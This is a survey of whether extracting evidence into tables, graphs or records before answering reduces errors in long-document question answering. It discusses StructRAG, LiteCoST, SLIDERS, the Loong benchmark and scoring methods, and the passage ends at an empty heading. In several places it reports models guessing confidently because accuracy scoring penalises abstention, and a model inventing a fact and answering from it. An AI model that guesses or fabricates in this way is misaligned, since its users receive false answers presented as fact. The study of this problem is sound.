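# Structured intermediate outputs in long-document question answering: do they reduce hallucination and make answers easier to verify?

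## Answering from long documents, and the ways an answer can go wrong

Long-document question answering means answering a question from documents that run to tens or hundreds of pages, such as company reports, court judgments or research papers. A large language model (LLM), a program trained on very large amounts of text to generate text, can take in several such documents at once. Its context is the text it works from when it answers. The model can answer directly from its context, or it can first extract the relevant facts into an intermediate structure (a table, a graph or a set of records) and then answer from that. Researchers disagree about whether the extra step reduces errors and whether it makes answers easier to check.

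### One question, three reports

Suppose an analyst has the annual reports of three invented companies, each about 200 pages long, and asks which company owes the most. Alder Foods lists bank loans of €412 million. Birch Tools lists bank loans of 438,500 under a heading that gives all figures in thousands of euros, so its loans are €438.5 million. Cedar Freight lists bank loans of €310 million, and a note 38 pages later describes a bond of €145 million. Cedar owes the most, with a total of €455 million.

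In direct reading, the model receives all 600 pages and builds no intermediate structure. If all goes well, its answer is that Cedar Freight owes the most, at €455 million. That figure is a sum that appears nowhere in the reports, so an analyst who searches for it won't find it.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) cuts the documents into short passages, ranks them by how relevant they seem to the question, and gives the model only the top few. It could easily select the three lists of bank loans and miss Cedar's note, which contains the phrase "senior notes due 2031" but never the word "debt". The model would then compare 412, 438.5 and 310 and name Birch. Retrieving more passages might bring in the note, but also more irrelevant text.

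The third method has the model fill in a row for each company before it answers:

| Company | Bank loans (€m) | Bonds (€m) | Total (€m) | Pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder Foods | 412 | null | 412 | 88 |
| Birch Tools | 438.5 | null | 438.5 | 74 |
| Cedar Freight | 310 | 145 | 455 | 93, 131 |

The entry "null" means the report mentions no bonds. The answer now follows from the Total column, and the analyst has four pages to look up. The table can still be wrong, because a model that extracts values can miss Cedar's note just as a retriever can.

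A table suits questions that compare the same attributes across many things, while a graph suits questions about how things connect. *StructRAG* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that chooses a structure to fit each question. It writes graphs as lists of triples, each with a head, a relationship and a tail. Cedar's bond would become (Cedar Freight, issued, 2031 bond) and (2031 bond, has value, €145 million). A normalised record holds one fact in named fields, with names, dates and units converted to a common form. An example is "company: Birch Tools; item: bank loans; amount: 438.5; unit: millions of euros".

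For all of these forms, the schema specifies the fields and the type, unit and format of each value. Provenance records where in the source a value came from, usually as a quoted span and its location. In the example, the schema requires every value in a money column to be a number in millions of euros or null, and the page column gives limited provenance. *Long-Document QA with Chain-of-Structured-Thought and Fine-Tuned SLMs* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the model writes a new, minimal schema for each question, fills it with normalised values and links the result to the source documents.

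### Four kinds of error

Each row below changes one cell of the correct table and leaves the rest alone.

| Error | Cell | In the report | In the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | Cedar, bonds | €145 million | null |
| Fabricated value | Alder, bonds | no bonds mentioned | 60 |
| Wrong value | Birch, bank loans | 438,500 thousand | 438,500 |
| Format error | Cedar, bank loans | €310 million | "about 310, see note" |

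An omission is a value in the source that is missing from the output. A fabricated value has no evidence in the source. A wrong value has a basis in the source, but the output reports it incorrectly. Here, the model copied Birch's digits but dropped the unit, which turns millions into billions. A format error is output that a program cannot parse or that breaks the schema, such as a phrase in a column meant for numbers.

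*ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026), a test of extraction from PDF files, draws much the same distinctions. Its scoring also distinguishes between a field with a value, a field explicitly set to null and a missing field, because omission loses true information, while invention passes false information to the next system. A valid format is not evidence that the content is correct. On tables of sports results, six models including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 produced valid output in 27 of 30 attempts, but only 12.5% of fields passed, in part because the scoring was strict about long nested lists.

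Real extractions go wrong in these ways too. Liang and colleagues print a table of accounts receivable that one of their runs produced when asked which company had 30,179 dollars outstanding. The row for the right company, CirTran Corp, reads "None", and the model using the table answered that the information was not there. Another row contains "4,483,1", which breaks off in the middle of a group of digits. Whether that counts as a wrong value or a format error depends on the schema. A text field would accept it, a strict number field would reject it, and a parser might strip the commas and read 44,831.

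An accuracy score, the share of final answers that are right, hides most of this detail. Omitting Cedar's bond and misreading Birch's unit both put Birch first, so the final answer doesn't show which error occurred, although the first calls for a more thorough search and the second for a check on units. The invented €60 million would put Alder first. If the model had invented €20 million instead, Cedar would still come first, and the answer would count as correct even though the table contained a false figure.

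Accuracy scores also give no credit for admitting ignorance. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) explains how this encourages guessing. If a model has probability *p* of being right, a guess scores *p* on average and an abstention scores zero, so guessing is never worse on average than abstaining. If every error loses *L* points, a guess scores *p* − *L*(1 − *p*) on average, which beats abstaining only when *p* is above *L*/(1 + *L*). That threshold is 50% for a penalty of one point and 75% for a penalty of three. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions with no documents attached. The older model o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% incorrectly. A small version of GPT-5 answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, since it declined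 to answer about half. The same arithmetic applies to a cell that a model can either fill or leave null.

### Correct, supported and checkable

An answer is correct if it matches the facts, supported if the documents contain sufficient evidence for it, and checkable if a reader can confirm that support with reasonable effort. Even a full count of errors does not measure whether answers are checkable.

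An answer can easily have one of these properties without the others. If page 131 were missing from the scan of Cedar's report, a model might still name Cedar because the company's accounts were in its training data. That answer would be correct, but the scanned documents would not support it. If Birch had misprinted its own debt, an answer that repeated the misprint would be supported but false. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) discusses a related distinction from earlier work between factuality errors, which conflict with the world, and faithfulness errors, which conflict with the text or instructions the model received. The answer "Cedar, €455 million" is correct and supported, but without page numbers the analyst would have to search 600 pages to check it.

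*Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a study of clinical answers backed by verbatim quotations, divides checkability into three measurable parts: whether every claim has a quotation, whether the quotation matches the source, and whether it is enough to establish the claim. The third is easy to overlook, but even an accurate quotation of Cedar's €310 million in bank loans would not establish that Cedar owes the most.

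A citation can also make an answer look better supported than it is. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) traced the internal components that lead Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, to add a citation, and found that these components rely heavily on whether the same names occur in the question and the document. The study covered only this model, working with one document at a time, so larger models may not do the same. Even so, the model generates the page column in the example table along with the rest, so someone has to check it too.

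Provenance therefore makes an answer easier to check but does not verify it. *Data Citation for Large Language Models* (2026) lists verification and the tracing of origins as separate functions of citation. *Beyond Isolated Dots* (Zhong, Mo and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for building tables from long documents, starts from the premise that answers in paragraphs are notoriously hard to verify. This is plausible, but comparing models' scores cannot establish it. Establishing it would require having people or programs check the answers.

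### How experiments score answers

The oldest method is exact match, which counts an answer as correct only if it is identical to a reference answer or a listed variant. It takes little compute and is repeatable, but it marks "Cedar Freight plc" wrong if the list has only "Cedar Freight". *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* points out that a failed match does not by itself prove a hallucination, because the answer may be valid but missing from the list.

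Longer answers need more flexible grading, and most experiments on this subject use an LLM judge, a language model that grades each answer against a reference, usually from 0 to 100. Researchers report the average score, the perfect rate (the share of answers with full marks), or both. The two can rank systems differently. *Leave No Document Behind* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models could find a fact in one of several documents. Gemini 1.5 Pro had the higher average, 75.0 against 74.0 for GPT-4o, while GPT-4o had the higher perfect rate, 62% against 56%. An answer that gets four of five companies right earns partial credit in the average but none in the perfect rate, so the perfect rate is closer to what an analyst needs when the fifth company is important.

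Wang and colleagues instructed their judge to consider accuracy, hallucination and completeness and to return one overall score, so a 60 may reflect an omission or a fabricated claim. Their grading prompt contains the reference answer and the model's answer but none of the source documents, so the score can reflect departures from the reference but not whether the documents support what the model wrote.

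Researchers can also score the table itself. Zhong and colleagues report whether a program can parse it, the score an LLM judge gives it from 0 to 100, and a cell F1 score, which combines the share of produced cells that are correct with the share of required cells that the model found. These measures can differ widely. When Gemini 2.5 Flash was tested on financial reports without being prompted to reason step by step, 94% of its tables could be parsed and the judge gave them an average score of 61, but cell F1 was only 1.6%.

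### The Loong benchmark

Several of the main experiments use Loong, the benchmark that Wang and colleagues introduced in *Leave No Document Behind*. It has 1,600 questions in English and Chinese, of which 700 are on financial reports, 500 on legal cases and 400 on research papers. Each question comes with an average of about 11 documents, nearly all from 2024. The questions are grouped by input length into four bands, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words): 10,000–50,000, 50,000–100,000, 100,000–200,000 and 200,000–250,000.

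| Task | Questions | What the model must do |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlight locating | 250 | Find evidence in one document among similar ones |
| Comparison | 300 | Find values in several documents and compare them |
| Clustering | 641 | Sort evidence from several documents into groups |
| Chain of reasoning | 409 | Follow a logical or temporal path across documents |

The question about the three companies would be a comparison. Wang and colleagues wanted every document to matter, so that a model that skipped one would fail. The spotlight questions are a deliberate exception, in which the other documents serve as distractions. *SPD-RAG* (2026) singles out Loong among similar benchmarks for requiring the model to use all the documents.

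Loong also provides the baselines for later systems. GPT-4o averaged 53.5 when it read the documents directly and between 33 and 47 with RAG, depending on the retriever and the number of passages. RAG scored lower because retrieval often missed whole documents. On the financial questions, even 50 retrieved passages included something from every document at most 64% of the time. RAG did slightly better than direct reading only in the longest band. There, direct reading was at a disadvantage because GPT-4o could take only 128,000 tokens and Wang and colleagues left out documents that did not fit. A system that extracts from one document at a time avoids that limit and may score higher because it has read everything, whatever structure it uses.

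To write Loong's financial questions, Wang and colleagues picked hundreds of key attributes by hand, had GPT-4o extract their values from the reports, and then worked from those values without going back to the full text. GPT-4o also had to cite evidence and recheck its labels, and people reviewed the results. Because someone could write these questions from a table, they seem likely to suit methods that build one. We cannot learn much from them about questions whose answers wouldn't fit in a table.

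Scores in *Realize What Matters* (2026) are not directly comparable with those from Wang and colleagues. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge, while *Realize What Matters* uses GPT-5.4-mini, counts only full marks as correct and drops the shortest band.

### The main positions

Liang and colleagues, among others, argue that extracting information into a structure before answering reduces omissions and invented values and leaves a record that people and programs can check. Critics argue that extraction adds errors and discards context the question may need, and that the tidy output makes both problems harder to notice. Others would have the model work from the original text and attach a quotation to each claim so that its answers can be checked. Li and colleagues choose the format to suit the question, using tables for statistical comparisons, graphs for long chains of inference, and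 plain passages for simple facts.

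## The case for extracting evidence before answering

Advocates of intermediate structures argue that direct reading fails because the model has to do too many things at once. To say which of three companies owes the most, for example, it has to find a few figures in hundreds of pages, convert them to the same units, keep track of which company each belongs to, and add them up. The reader sees only the final answer. The advocates propose splitting the work into steps, each of which would be easier to get right and would produce a result the reader can check.

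### Why extract first

Most arguments for extraction start with the problem of scattered evidence. RAG can miss some of it, and Li and colleagues add that the passages it does find don't show how facts in different places connect. Liang and colleagues object to asking a model for a whole table at once, because the model omits or invents information when the evidence is spread over many documents. Extraction is supposed to help by giving the model a short list of things to look for in each document. For example, when the model reads Cedar Freight's report, it only has to fill in Cedar's row and doesn't have to deal with the other 400 pages.

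Differences in units and wording cause trouble even when the model finds all the evidence. *Contexts are Never Long Enough*, a 2026 Stanford University paper by Joshi, Shethia and colleagues, gives the example of a temperature that appears as 75°F in one passage and 24°C in another. Free-text notes would keep both forms, and one note might be a bare number while another ran to a paragraph. A program can't sort or add such notes. A schema fixes the unit and format before extraction starts, so Birch's 438,500 thousand and Cedar's 310 million end up on the same scale.

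Models also lose track of information in long inputs. A common remedy is to cut the documents into chunks, have a model take notes on each one, and have it answer from the notes. Joshi and colleagues argue that this only postpones the problem, which they call the aggregation bottleneck, because the notes grow with the documents until they are also too long. One of their test collections consists of 100 company filings with 36 million tokens. Chunks of 4,000 tokens would make 9,000 chunks, and if each produced a 200-token note, the notes would come to 1.8 million tokens. GPT-4.1, one of the main models in their experiments, can take 1 million. A database might hold just as much material, but the model can write a query to retrieve the relevant rows instead of reading it all.

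Another argument is that a table shows what is missing. If a model leaves Cedar's bond out of a paragraph, the reader sees no gap, but in a table the cell under "Bonds" would be empty. *DocTabQA* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that writes all the row and column headings first, then fills the table cell by cell, and finally reviews the result. It therefore has a complete list of the figures it needs before it fills in any of them. An empty cell can still mean either that the report doesn't give the figure or that the model missed it, so someone has to go back to the report to check.

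Finally, a program can do the arithmetic. With the three companies in a database table called "debt", this query in SQL, the standard language for databases, finds the one that owes the most:

```
SELECT company, bank_loans + COALESCE(bonds, 0) AS total
FROM debt
ORDER BY total DESC
LIMIT 1;
```

The database returns Cedar Freight and 455 every time. The query uses COALESCE to replace nulls with zero because in SQL a number plus null is null, so Alder and Birch would otherwise have no totals. Zero is correct if a company has no bonds, but wrong if the model overlooked them. The program prevents calculation errors, but any errors in the table carry through to the answer.

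Database researchers have worked on the same idea, often mainly to reduce cost. Evaporate (2023) can have a language model read a sample of documents and write small programs to extract data from the rest. ZenDB (2024) uses the headings of similarly laid-out documents to find the sections that a query needs. Doctopus (2025) stays within a budget by choosing among extraction methods, some of which need no language model. These systems suit a collection that people will query many times for known attributes, whereas the systems below can design a new schema for each question.

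Advocates of extraction do not recommend it for every question. Liang and colleagues exclude open-ended questions about narratives, and Joshi and colleagues expect little benefit for highly subjective or abstract ones. Joshi and colleagues did use their system to summarise three machine-learning papers. It built five linked tables, including ones for contributions, methods and findings, and filled them with 117 records. But these tables were closer to well-organised notes, because their fields held free text, which a database cannot usefully add up or compare.

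### StructRAG

Li and colleagues published StructRAG in October 2024. The models it used are now well out of date, but its design is still a clear example of matching the structure to the question.

Li and colleagues took the idea from psychology. According to cognitive load theory, people condense scattered information before they reason about it, and according to cognitive fit theory, they prefer different formats for different tasks. Li and colleagues suggest that language models may benefit in the same way. The analogy is a reasonable motive for building the system but weak evidence that it works, because a model's context limits differ from those of human memory.

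A small model called the router makes the first decision. It receives the question along with the title or first few sentences of each document, and it picks one of five structures:

| Structure | Intended use | Written as |
|---|---|---|
| Table | Statistics and comparisons | Rows and columns |
| Graph | Long chains of inference | Triples |
| Algorithm | Planning | Pseudocode |
| Catalogue | Summaries | Numbered sections and subsections |
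| Chunks | Simple facts | Plain passages |

Li and colleagues had no examples of which structure suits which task, so they created some. They collected a few tasks by hand and used a language model to generate more, each with a question and the opening content of some documents. For each task, a model simulated a solution with each type of structure, and a judge model compared the solutions. This produced 900 training pairs, each with a preferred structure and a rejected one.

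The router learned from these pairs through direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a model on comparisons. DPO minimises this loss:

loss = −log σ( β [ log( π(*w*) / π₀(*w*) ) − log( π(*l*) / π₀(*l*) ) ] )

Here π is the probability the router gives a structure, π₀ is the probability it gave before training, σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls the strength of the effect. The loss falls when the router makes the preferred structure more likely than before and the rejected one less likely. The preferences come from a judge model's assessments of simulated solutions, so the router may learn the judge's biases along with anything that leads to better answers.

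Next, a larger model reads the documents one at a time and writes the chosen structure for each. For tables, it must identify the names and attributes in the question, search the document for them, and note which company's report the table came from. Reading each document separately should prevent omissions, and noting the source should prevent the model from attributing one company's figures to another.

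The instructions give less protection against fabricated values. When a document doesn't contain what the question needs, they tell the model to extract "a small amount of information that is most relevant". A model that has to return something might list Alder's bank loans if it finds no bonds. It would be safer for the schema to allow an escape value, such as null, when the source doesn't contain the information.

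The model splits the question into simpler ones, extracts the part of the structure that each one needs, and combines the results into an answer. For the debt question, it might look up each company's loans and each company's bonds separately. This should keep the model from missing a figure that is already in the table when it answers.

StructRAG puts the structures from all the documents together without a reconciliation step to merge, deduplicate and correct records from different parts of the documents. It also gives the model the whole collection for each of the simpler questions, so with enough documents it would run into the aggregation bottleneck that Joshi and colleagues describe.

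### LiteCoST

Liang and colleagues built LiteCoST to get the benefits of extraction without running a large model on every document. A large model (GPT-4o) produces worked examples, and small models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters learn from them. The small models are faster, and an organisation can run them on its own computers, which helps if the documents are confidential.

The large model first chooses a table, a graph or plain chunks based on the question alone. It then lists the types of information the structure must hold, such as company, revenue and year. If the question involves a formula, the list includes each input separately. For a measure of how quickly a company pays its suppliers, the inputs might be accounts payable, the cost of goods sold and inventory. This schema is meant to prevent omissions, because the model is less likely to miss an input that has its own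 column. The schema is also minimal, so the model doesn't have to fill columns that the question doesn't need.

The model then extracts the information and writes down its intermediate results, which Liang and colleagues call a trace. For a table, the trace has four stages:

1. List the relevant names and values in the text. This is a guard against omissions.
2. Link them, for example by pairing Cedar Freight with €145 million. This is a guard against wrong values, such as a correct figure in the wrong row.
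3. Arrange the linked values in a draft table that follows the schema.
4. Rewrite the draft in a fixed layout that a program can read. This is a guard against format errors.

The model must not invent data or do any calculations. If nothing in the text directly matches a column, the model may use a related value but must label it as inferred. The label should make fabricated values easier to spot, if the model can distinguish inferred values from those stated in the text.

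To verify the structure, a model then answers the question from it alone, and GPT-4o compares the result with the known correct answer. An answer of "I don't know" counts as wrong, while 98% counts as a match for 0.98. Examples that pass become training data. When an example fails, the model receives the documents and the faulty table again and is told to change only the rows with missing or conflicting data. This repeats until an evaluator judges that the table can answer the question or the attempts reach a limit.

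The verification step needs the correct answer, so it can improve the training data but can't check the answer to a new question. It also misses errors that don't change the answer, such as an invented €20 million of bonds for Alder, so flawed tables can end up in the training set.

The small models first go through supervised fine-tuning, in which they learn to reproduce the traces and structures. After that comes reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own attempts and learns from the rewards they receive. The method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model write several attempts at each question, five in this case, and compares them with one another. If attempt *i* receives reward *r*ᵢ, its advantage is

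*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If the five rewards are 2.5, 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5, the mean is 1.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.71, so the best attempt has an advantage of about +1.41 and the worst about −1.41. Training makes attempts with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. A penalty limits how far the model moves from its earlier behaviour.

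The total reward is the sum of three parts. One is the format reward, which gives an attempt 1 point if it contains one block of reasoning with labelled steps and one block for the answer, half a point if the steps have no labels, and nothing otherwise.

The answer reward compares the attempt's structure with a reference structure:

score = 0.3 × match in form + 0.7 × match in meaning

Fixed rules score the match in form, such as whether the rows and columns line up, and GPT-4o-mini scores the match in meaning. GPT-4o-mini deducts heavily for missing core fields, which should discourage omissions. It also checks that numbers, units and names agree, but ignores harmless differences such as 10M in place of 10,000,000. Under the reward's weights, a table with the right shape but entirely wrong contents could still earn 0.3 out of 1.

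A language model judges whether each step in the trace agrees with the reference trace, and the process reward is the share of steps that do. This reward can reflect smaller mistakes, such as a correct amount paired with the wrong company, and it gives the model more guidance than a single score for the final table. Liang and colleagues multiply it by a factor that is positive when the answer is correct and negative when the answer is wrong or the reasoning is needlessly long. Taken literally, the formula has the odd effect of penalizing wrong attempts more when more of their steps are correct.

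The trained small model extracts a structure from each document, and the system merges these structures. In the experiments, GPT-4o then answered from the merged structure, so the small model replaced the large one only for extraction.

### SLIDERS

Joshi and colleagues built SLIDERS to avoid the aggregation bottleneck. It stores the extracted records in a database, and a language model answers questions by writing SQL queries. Because SLIDERS reads documents in pieces, records from different pieces can repeat, complete or contradict one another, and most of the design deals with this problem.

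#### Chunks that carry their context

SLIDERS splits each document into chunks of up to 16,000 characters, keeping paragraphs and tables whole where possible. Each chunk includes the document's title, a short description of the document, and the headings above the chunk. This added context mainly guards against wrong values. If a chunk contained Birch's table without its heading, the model would have no indication that the figures are in thousands.

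#### Designing the schema

A model then designs the schema from the question and the descriptions of the documents, which Joshi and colleagues call schema induction. It defines one or more tables, and each field in a table has six parts: (name, description, type, unit, scale, normalisation rule). A field for the bonds in the three reports might look like this:

| Part | Value |
|---|---|
| Name | bonds |
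| Description | Amount owed on bonds, including senior notes and debentures |
| Type | decimal number |
| Unit | euros |
| Scale | millions |
| Normalisation rule | Convert other currencies to euros |

The description should include common synonyms to make omissions less likely. Here, the synonyms would lead the model to Cedar's senior notes. The type, unit and scale guard against format errors and wrong values. The schema must also include any inputs needed for later calculations, and missing values must be recorded as null, not zero.

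The model also gets advice from a small library covering different types of question and document. For a multiple-choice question, for instance, the schema should have room for reasons for and against each option, and it can label an option "supported", "contradicted" or "insufficient evidence".

#### Extraction

SLIDERS rewrites the question before extraction. To explain why, Joshi and colleagues give the example of a request for the second poem about the Great Wall of China in a set of documents. Suppose the first chunk contains one such poem and the second chunk contains two. A model that looks for "the second poem" in each chunk finds nothing in the first. In the second, it skips the correct poem and picks the next one, which is the third overall. SLIDERS therefore has the model extract every poem about the Great Wall, and identifies the second one only after combining the records from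 all the chunks.

To guard against fabricated values, the model skips chunks that contain nothing relevant. It extracts rows from the rest, and each entry in a row has a value, a quoted span showing where the value came from, and a rationale explaining how the model got from the quotation to the value. If no text supports a value, both the value and the quotation must be null. This rule also guards against fabrication, since a program can check whether a quotation occurs in the document.

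A mistake in the extraction prompt shows why the rationale is useful. In the prompt's worked example, revenue is $1.23 billion and the field has no scale, so the correct entry is 1,230,000,000. The rationale gives this figure, but the value beside it is 1230. A reader who saw only the value would have little reason to doubt it, but comparing it with the rationale exposes the mistake.

#### Reconciliation

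The extracted table is usually messy because the same fact can appear in several chunks. Comparing every pair of rows would take too long, since 1,000 rows make 499,500 pairs. SLIDERS first groups rows that describe the same thing. If the 1,000 rows fell into 100 groups of ten, there would be only 4,500 pairs to compare within the groups.

To form the groups, a model chooses a primary key, the field or combination of fields that identifies what a row is about. For company accounts, the key might be the company and the reporting period. It should never include the measured amount, because rows with different amounts for the same item must be in the same group. A key that is too broad can also cause errors. If a table holds both revenue and expenses and the key leaves out the type of figure, SLIDERS could treat the two as conflicting values for the same thing and delete one. The model chooses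 the key three times, and the majority choice is used.

Names have to match before grouping can work, so the model looks for variants such as "Adele" and "Adele Laurie Blue Adkins" and gives them a single form. Otherwise, the database would count one singer as two.

Within each group, a model decides what the rows need and writes SQL to do it. There are three main operations:

| Operation | When it applies | Error it is meant to prevent |
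|---|---|---|
| Deduplication | Several rows state the same fact | Wrong totals from counting a fact twice |
| Conflict resolution | Rows give different values for one field | Wrong values |
| Consolidation | Each row has part of the information | Omissions |

A printed log shows the process for the manufacturer 3M. The system had extracted eight rows for the 2022 financial year, some for the whole company and some for divisions such as health care. The question was about the whole company, so the model removed all but one row, which came from a table labelled "Total Company" and listed operating income of 6,539 and net sales of 34,229. This suited the question, but a later question about the health care division would need a new extraction or a copy of the original rows.

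That outcome follows from the instructions, which set a goal of exactly one row per group unless the remaining rows describe different things. The model then compares the table before and after the change, but only to confirm that the SQL made the intended change. It does not reconsider whether the decision was right.

#### Answering with SQL

In the last step, the model sees the schema and some statistics about the table, writes a query, looks at the result, and revises the query if necessary. For one question about the chipmaker AMD, the query joins tables of depreciation and amortisation expenses and revenues by company and year, divides one figure by the other, and rounds the percentage to two decimal places. The database does the calculation, which prevents arithmetic errors. If a query returns nothing, the model has to try another before concluding that the information is missing, because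 the query may be wrong. The model then writes the answer in ordinary language and can add a paragraph citing the rows and quotations that support it.

### BioLargo's accounts payable

Joshi and colleagues illustrate the whole process with a question from the Loong benchmark that asks for the accounts payable of BioLargo, Inc., meaning the money the company owes its suppliers. The source is a 2024 quarterly report that gives figures in thousands of dollars.

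The model designs a table with fields for company name, reporting period, accounts payable (in thousands) and currency. Two chunks of the report then produce different values.

| | Chunk 3 | Chunk 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the report | Balance sheet | Notes to the financial statements |
| Label in the report | Accounts payable and accrued expenses | Accounts payable |
| Extracted value | 1,740 | 1,663 |
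| Rationale, in brief | The balance sheet gives payables and accrued expenses as 1,740 | The statement gives total accounts payable as 1,663 |

Both rows concern the same company and period, so SLIDERS groups them and has to resolve the conflict. It can't choose between them from the numbers alone, so it needs the quotations, which preserve the labels. The balance sheet figure of 1,740 also covers accrued expenses, or costs incurred but not yet paid. The note in chunk 8 splits that total into 1,663 of accounts payable and 77 of accrued payroll. Since the field is for accounts payable alone, SLIDERS keeps 1,663 and applies the scale in the schema to get an answer of $1,663,000.

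The rules for resolving conflicts do not settle this choice. Under one rule, the model should use the value that best fits the field's definition and avoid broader or narrower figures, which supports 1,663. Under others, it should strongly prefer the place where a company formally reports an item, and rank financial statements above explanatory notes and final values above their components, which supports 1,740. The quotations and rationales give the model the evidence it needs, but it still has to decide which rule matters more.

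A third possible answer is $200,000, if the question means BioLargo alone, without the other businesses in its consolidated accounts. The note in chunk 8 has separate columns for BioLargo and ONM, and the BioLargo column lists accounts payable of 200. The figure of 1,663 is the total across all the columns. The rationale at least shows that the model used the total.

Loong's reference answer is 1,740, so a judge that followed it would mark SLIDERS wrong. Joshi and colleagues think the reference is mistaken. They are right if "accounts payable" is read strictly, but an analyst who works from balance sheets might well use the combined line, since BioLargo reports no other figure there. Readers can see from the quotations that the dispute is over which items to include, and can decide which figure suits their purpose.

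## The case for staying with the text

SLIDERS needed quotations from the report to settle the BioLargo question. Several research groups argue for keeping the original wording available until the model has answered. Their case is partly mathematical and partly about questions that don't fit in a table.

### What extraction can and cannot add

Let *A* be the answer, *Q* the question, *D* the documents and *S* the intermediate structure. The mutual information *I*(*A*; *S* | *Q*) is the amount by which seeing the structure reduces uncertainty about the answer, for someone who already knows the question. If a system computes the structure from the question and the documents alone, then

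*I*(*A*; *S* | *Q*) ≤ *I*(*A*; *D* | *Q*)

In words, the structure can't hold more information about the answer than the documents do. This is a case of the data processing inequality, and the proof is short. Someone who has the documents learns nothing more about the answer from a structure computed from them, so the two together are worth exactly as much as the documents. That total also equals the information in the structure plus whatever the documents would add to it:

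*I*(*A*; *D* | *Q*) = *I*(*A*; *S* | *Q*) + *I*(*A*; *D* | *S*, *Q*)

The last term can't be negative, which gives the inequality. It is also the exact amount that extraction lost.

Suppose an analyst starts with no idea which of the three companies owes the most. That uncertainty is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, and the full reports remove all of it. Now suppose that a table that lists only bank loans always rules out one company and leaves the other two equally likely. One bit of uncertainty remains, so the table supplied only about 0.58 bits. Further reasoning about the table cannot recover the missing bit, so the system has to return to the text to get it.

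*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) applies the inequality to teams of models that pass messages to one another. It argues that one model with the full context should do at least as well as a team, provided it can use that context. An intermediate structure is the same kind of message, passed from the extraction step to the answering step. A model might add something about Cedar from its training, but it could also do that when reading the documents directly, and the documents would not support the addition.

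Any benefit from extraction must therefore come from making information easier to use. This can help because the inequality describes an ideal reader, and models use long contexts imperfectly. A table with Birch's loans already in millions holds no more information than the report, but it makes a mistake less likely. *Single-Agent LLMs* accepts that if a model uses its context poorly enough, a well-designed team may recover more than a single reading would. *PACE* (2026) says the single model has the advantage only if both sides have the same number of tokens for reasoning and the single model does not get worse as its context grows.

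*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) uses a simplified mathematical model to work out when dividing the work helps. A reader makes more errors as its context grows, which is the attention tax, and dividing the work loses something each time one step passes its results to the next, which is the handoff tax. Dividing the work helps only if it reduces the attention tax by more than the handoff tax it adds, so it never helps a reader that handles long inputs as well as short ones. According to the paper, the opposing camps were "proving theorems about different curves and reporting them as theorems about agents". If this analysis is right, the case for extraction gets weaker as models improve at long inputs, unless the document collections grow as well.

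Pipelines can lose accuracy when one step hands over to the next. *The Decomposition Tax* (2026) reports losses of up to 40 points at these handoffs in pipelines where the first step reads a problem and each later step reads only the output of the step before. In the experiments, a step passed on either just the quantities and what the problem asks, or also every stated relationship between the quantities. A table can drop relationships in the same way. The entry "145" under "Bonds" doesn't show, for example, that another company guarantees the bond. The experiments also tried "re-grounding", which gives a later step the original problem. With 600 pages, that would amount to direct reading again, so a system for long documents needs a way to return to selected passages.

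### How errors multiply

One false fact in an intermediate step can ruin an answer. In *ALR²*, Li, Verga and colleagues (2024) had Cohere's Command-R model write out the relevant facts from a long text before answering. They asked it which device, apart from the Apple Remote, could control the program the remote was originally designed for. The correct answer, given in the text, was the keyboard's function keys. Command-R included in its facts an invented statement that the Siri Remote was compatible with the program, and then answered "Siri Remote".

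Many answers depend on several facts. If an answer needs *n* cells and each is independently right with probability *p*, then all of them are right with probability *p*ⁿ. For ten cells at 95% accuracy each, that is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60.

If a check repairs 80% of the wrong cells, the error rate per cell falls from 5% to 1%, *p* rises to 0.99, and the probability that all ten cells are right rises from about 0.60 to about 0.90. This assumes that the check never spoils a correct cell. If it spoiled 1% of them, that probability would be about 0.82. A larger table is less likely to be entirely right. Even at 0.99 per cell, a table with two cells for each of 100 companies would have no errors only about 13% of the time.

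In practice, errors in different cells aren't independent. A model that misses the heading "in thousands" gets every figure in Birch's table wrong. When errors cluster, more tables come out perfect than the formula predicts. At the extreme, if all ten cells were either right or wrong together, 95% of tables would be perfect. But a check by the same model could easily repeat the mistake, so it might fix far fewer than 80% of these errors. Some wrong cells, like the invented €20 million of bonds for Alder, also don't change the answer.

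Direct reading compounds errors too, because the same steps still have to go right. Li, Verga and colleagues tested a simple case by hiding the two halves of a ten-letter passkey in up to 128,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. Command-R+, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Haiku, all long superseded, mostly found a requested half at any length, but when they had to join the halves in the right order, accuracy fell sharply as the text grew. The advantage of direct reading is that a model that notices the word "thousands" late can still correct itself from the source, which it couldn't do if it had only the table.

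### Questions that no column anticipates

If the analyst next asks when Birch's bank loans fall due, someone has to go back to the reports, because the example table has no column for due dates. Pham (2026), in *Indexing Long Documents for LLM-Based Analysis*, raises this objection to Evaporate, Doctopus and ZenDB. People usually set the schema for such systems before they know what anyone will ask, so it lacks attributes that nobody anticipated.

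Pham adds that some questions do not suit a table, such as why a character in a film betrays a partner. The answer has to be pieced together from scenes across the film because there is no single value to look up. A cell could hold the word "jealousy", but then the extraction step would already have made the judgement and the answering step could only repeat it. The two sides largely agree here, since Liang and colleagues exclude such questions from LiteCoST.

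The complaint about unforeseen questions applies only partly to LiteCoST and SLIDERS, because both design a schema for each new question, though they must then repeat the extraction each time. They also design the schema before any full reading of the documents. If Cedar had guaranteed another company's debts, both schemas might leave out the guarantee, but an analyst who found it while reading would probably want to mention it.

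### Quoting before answering

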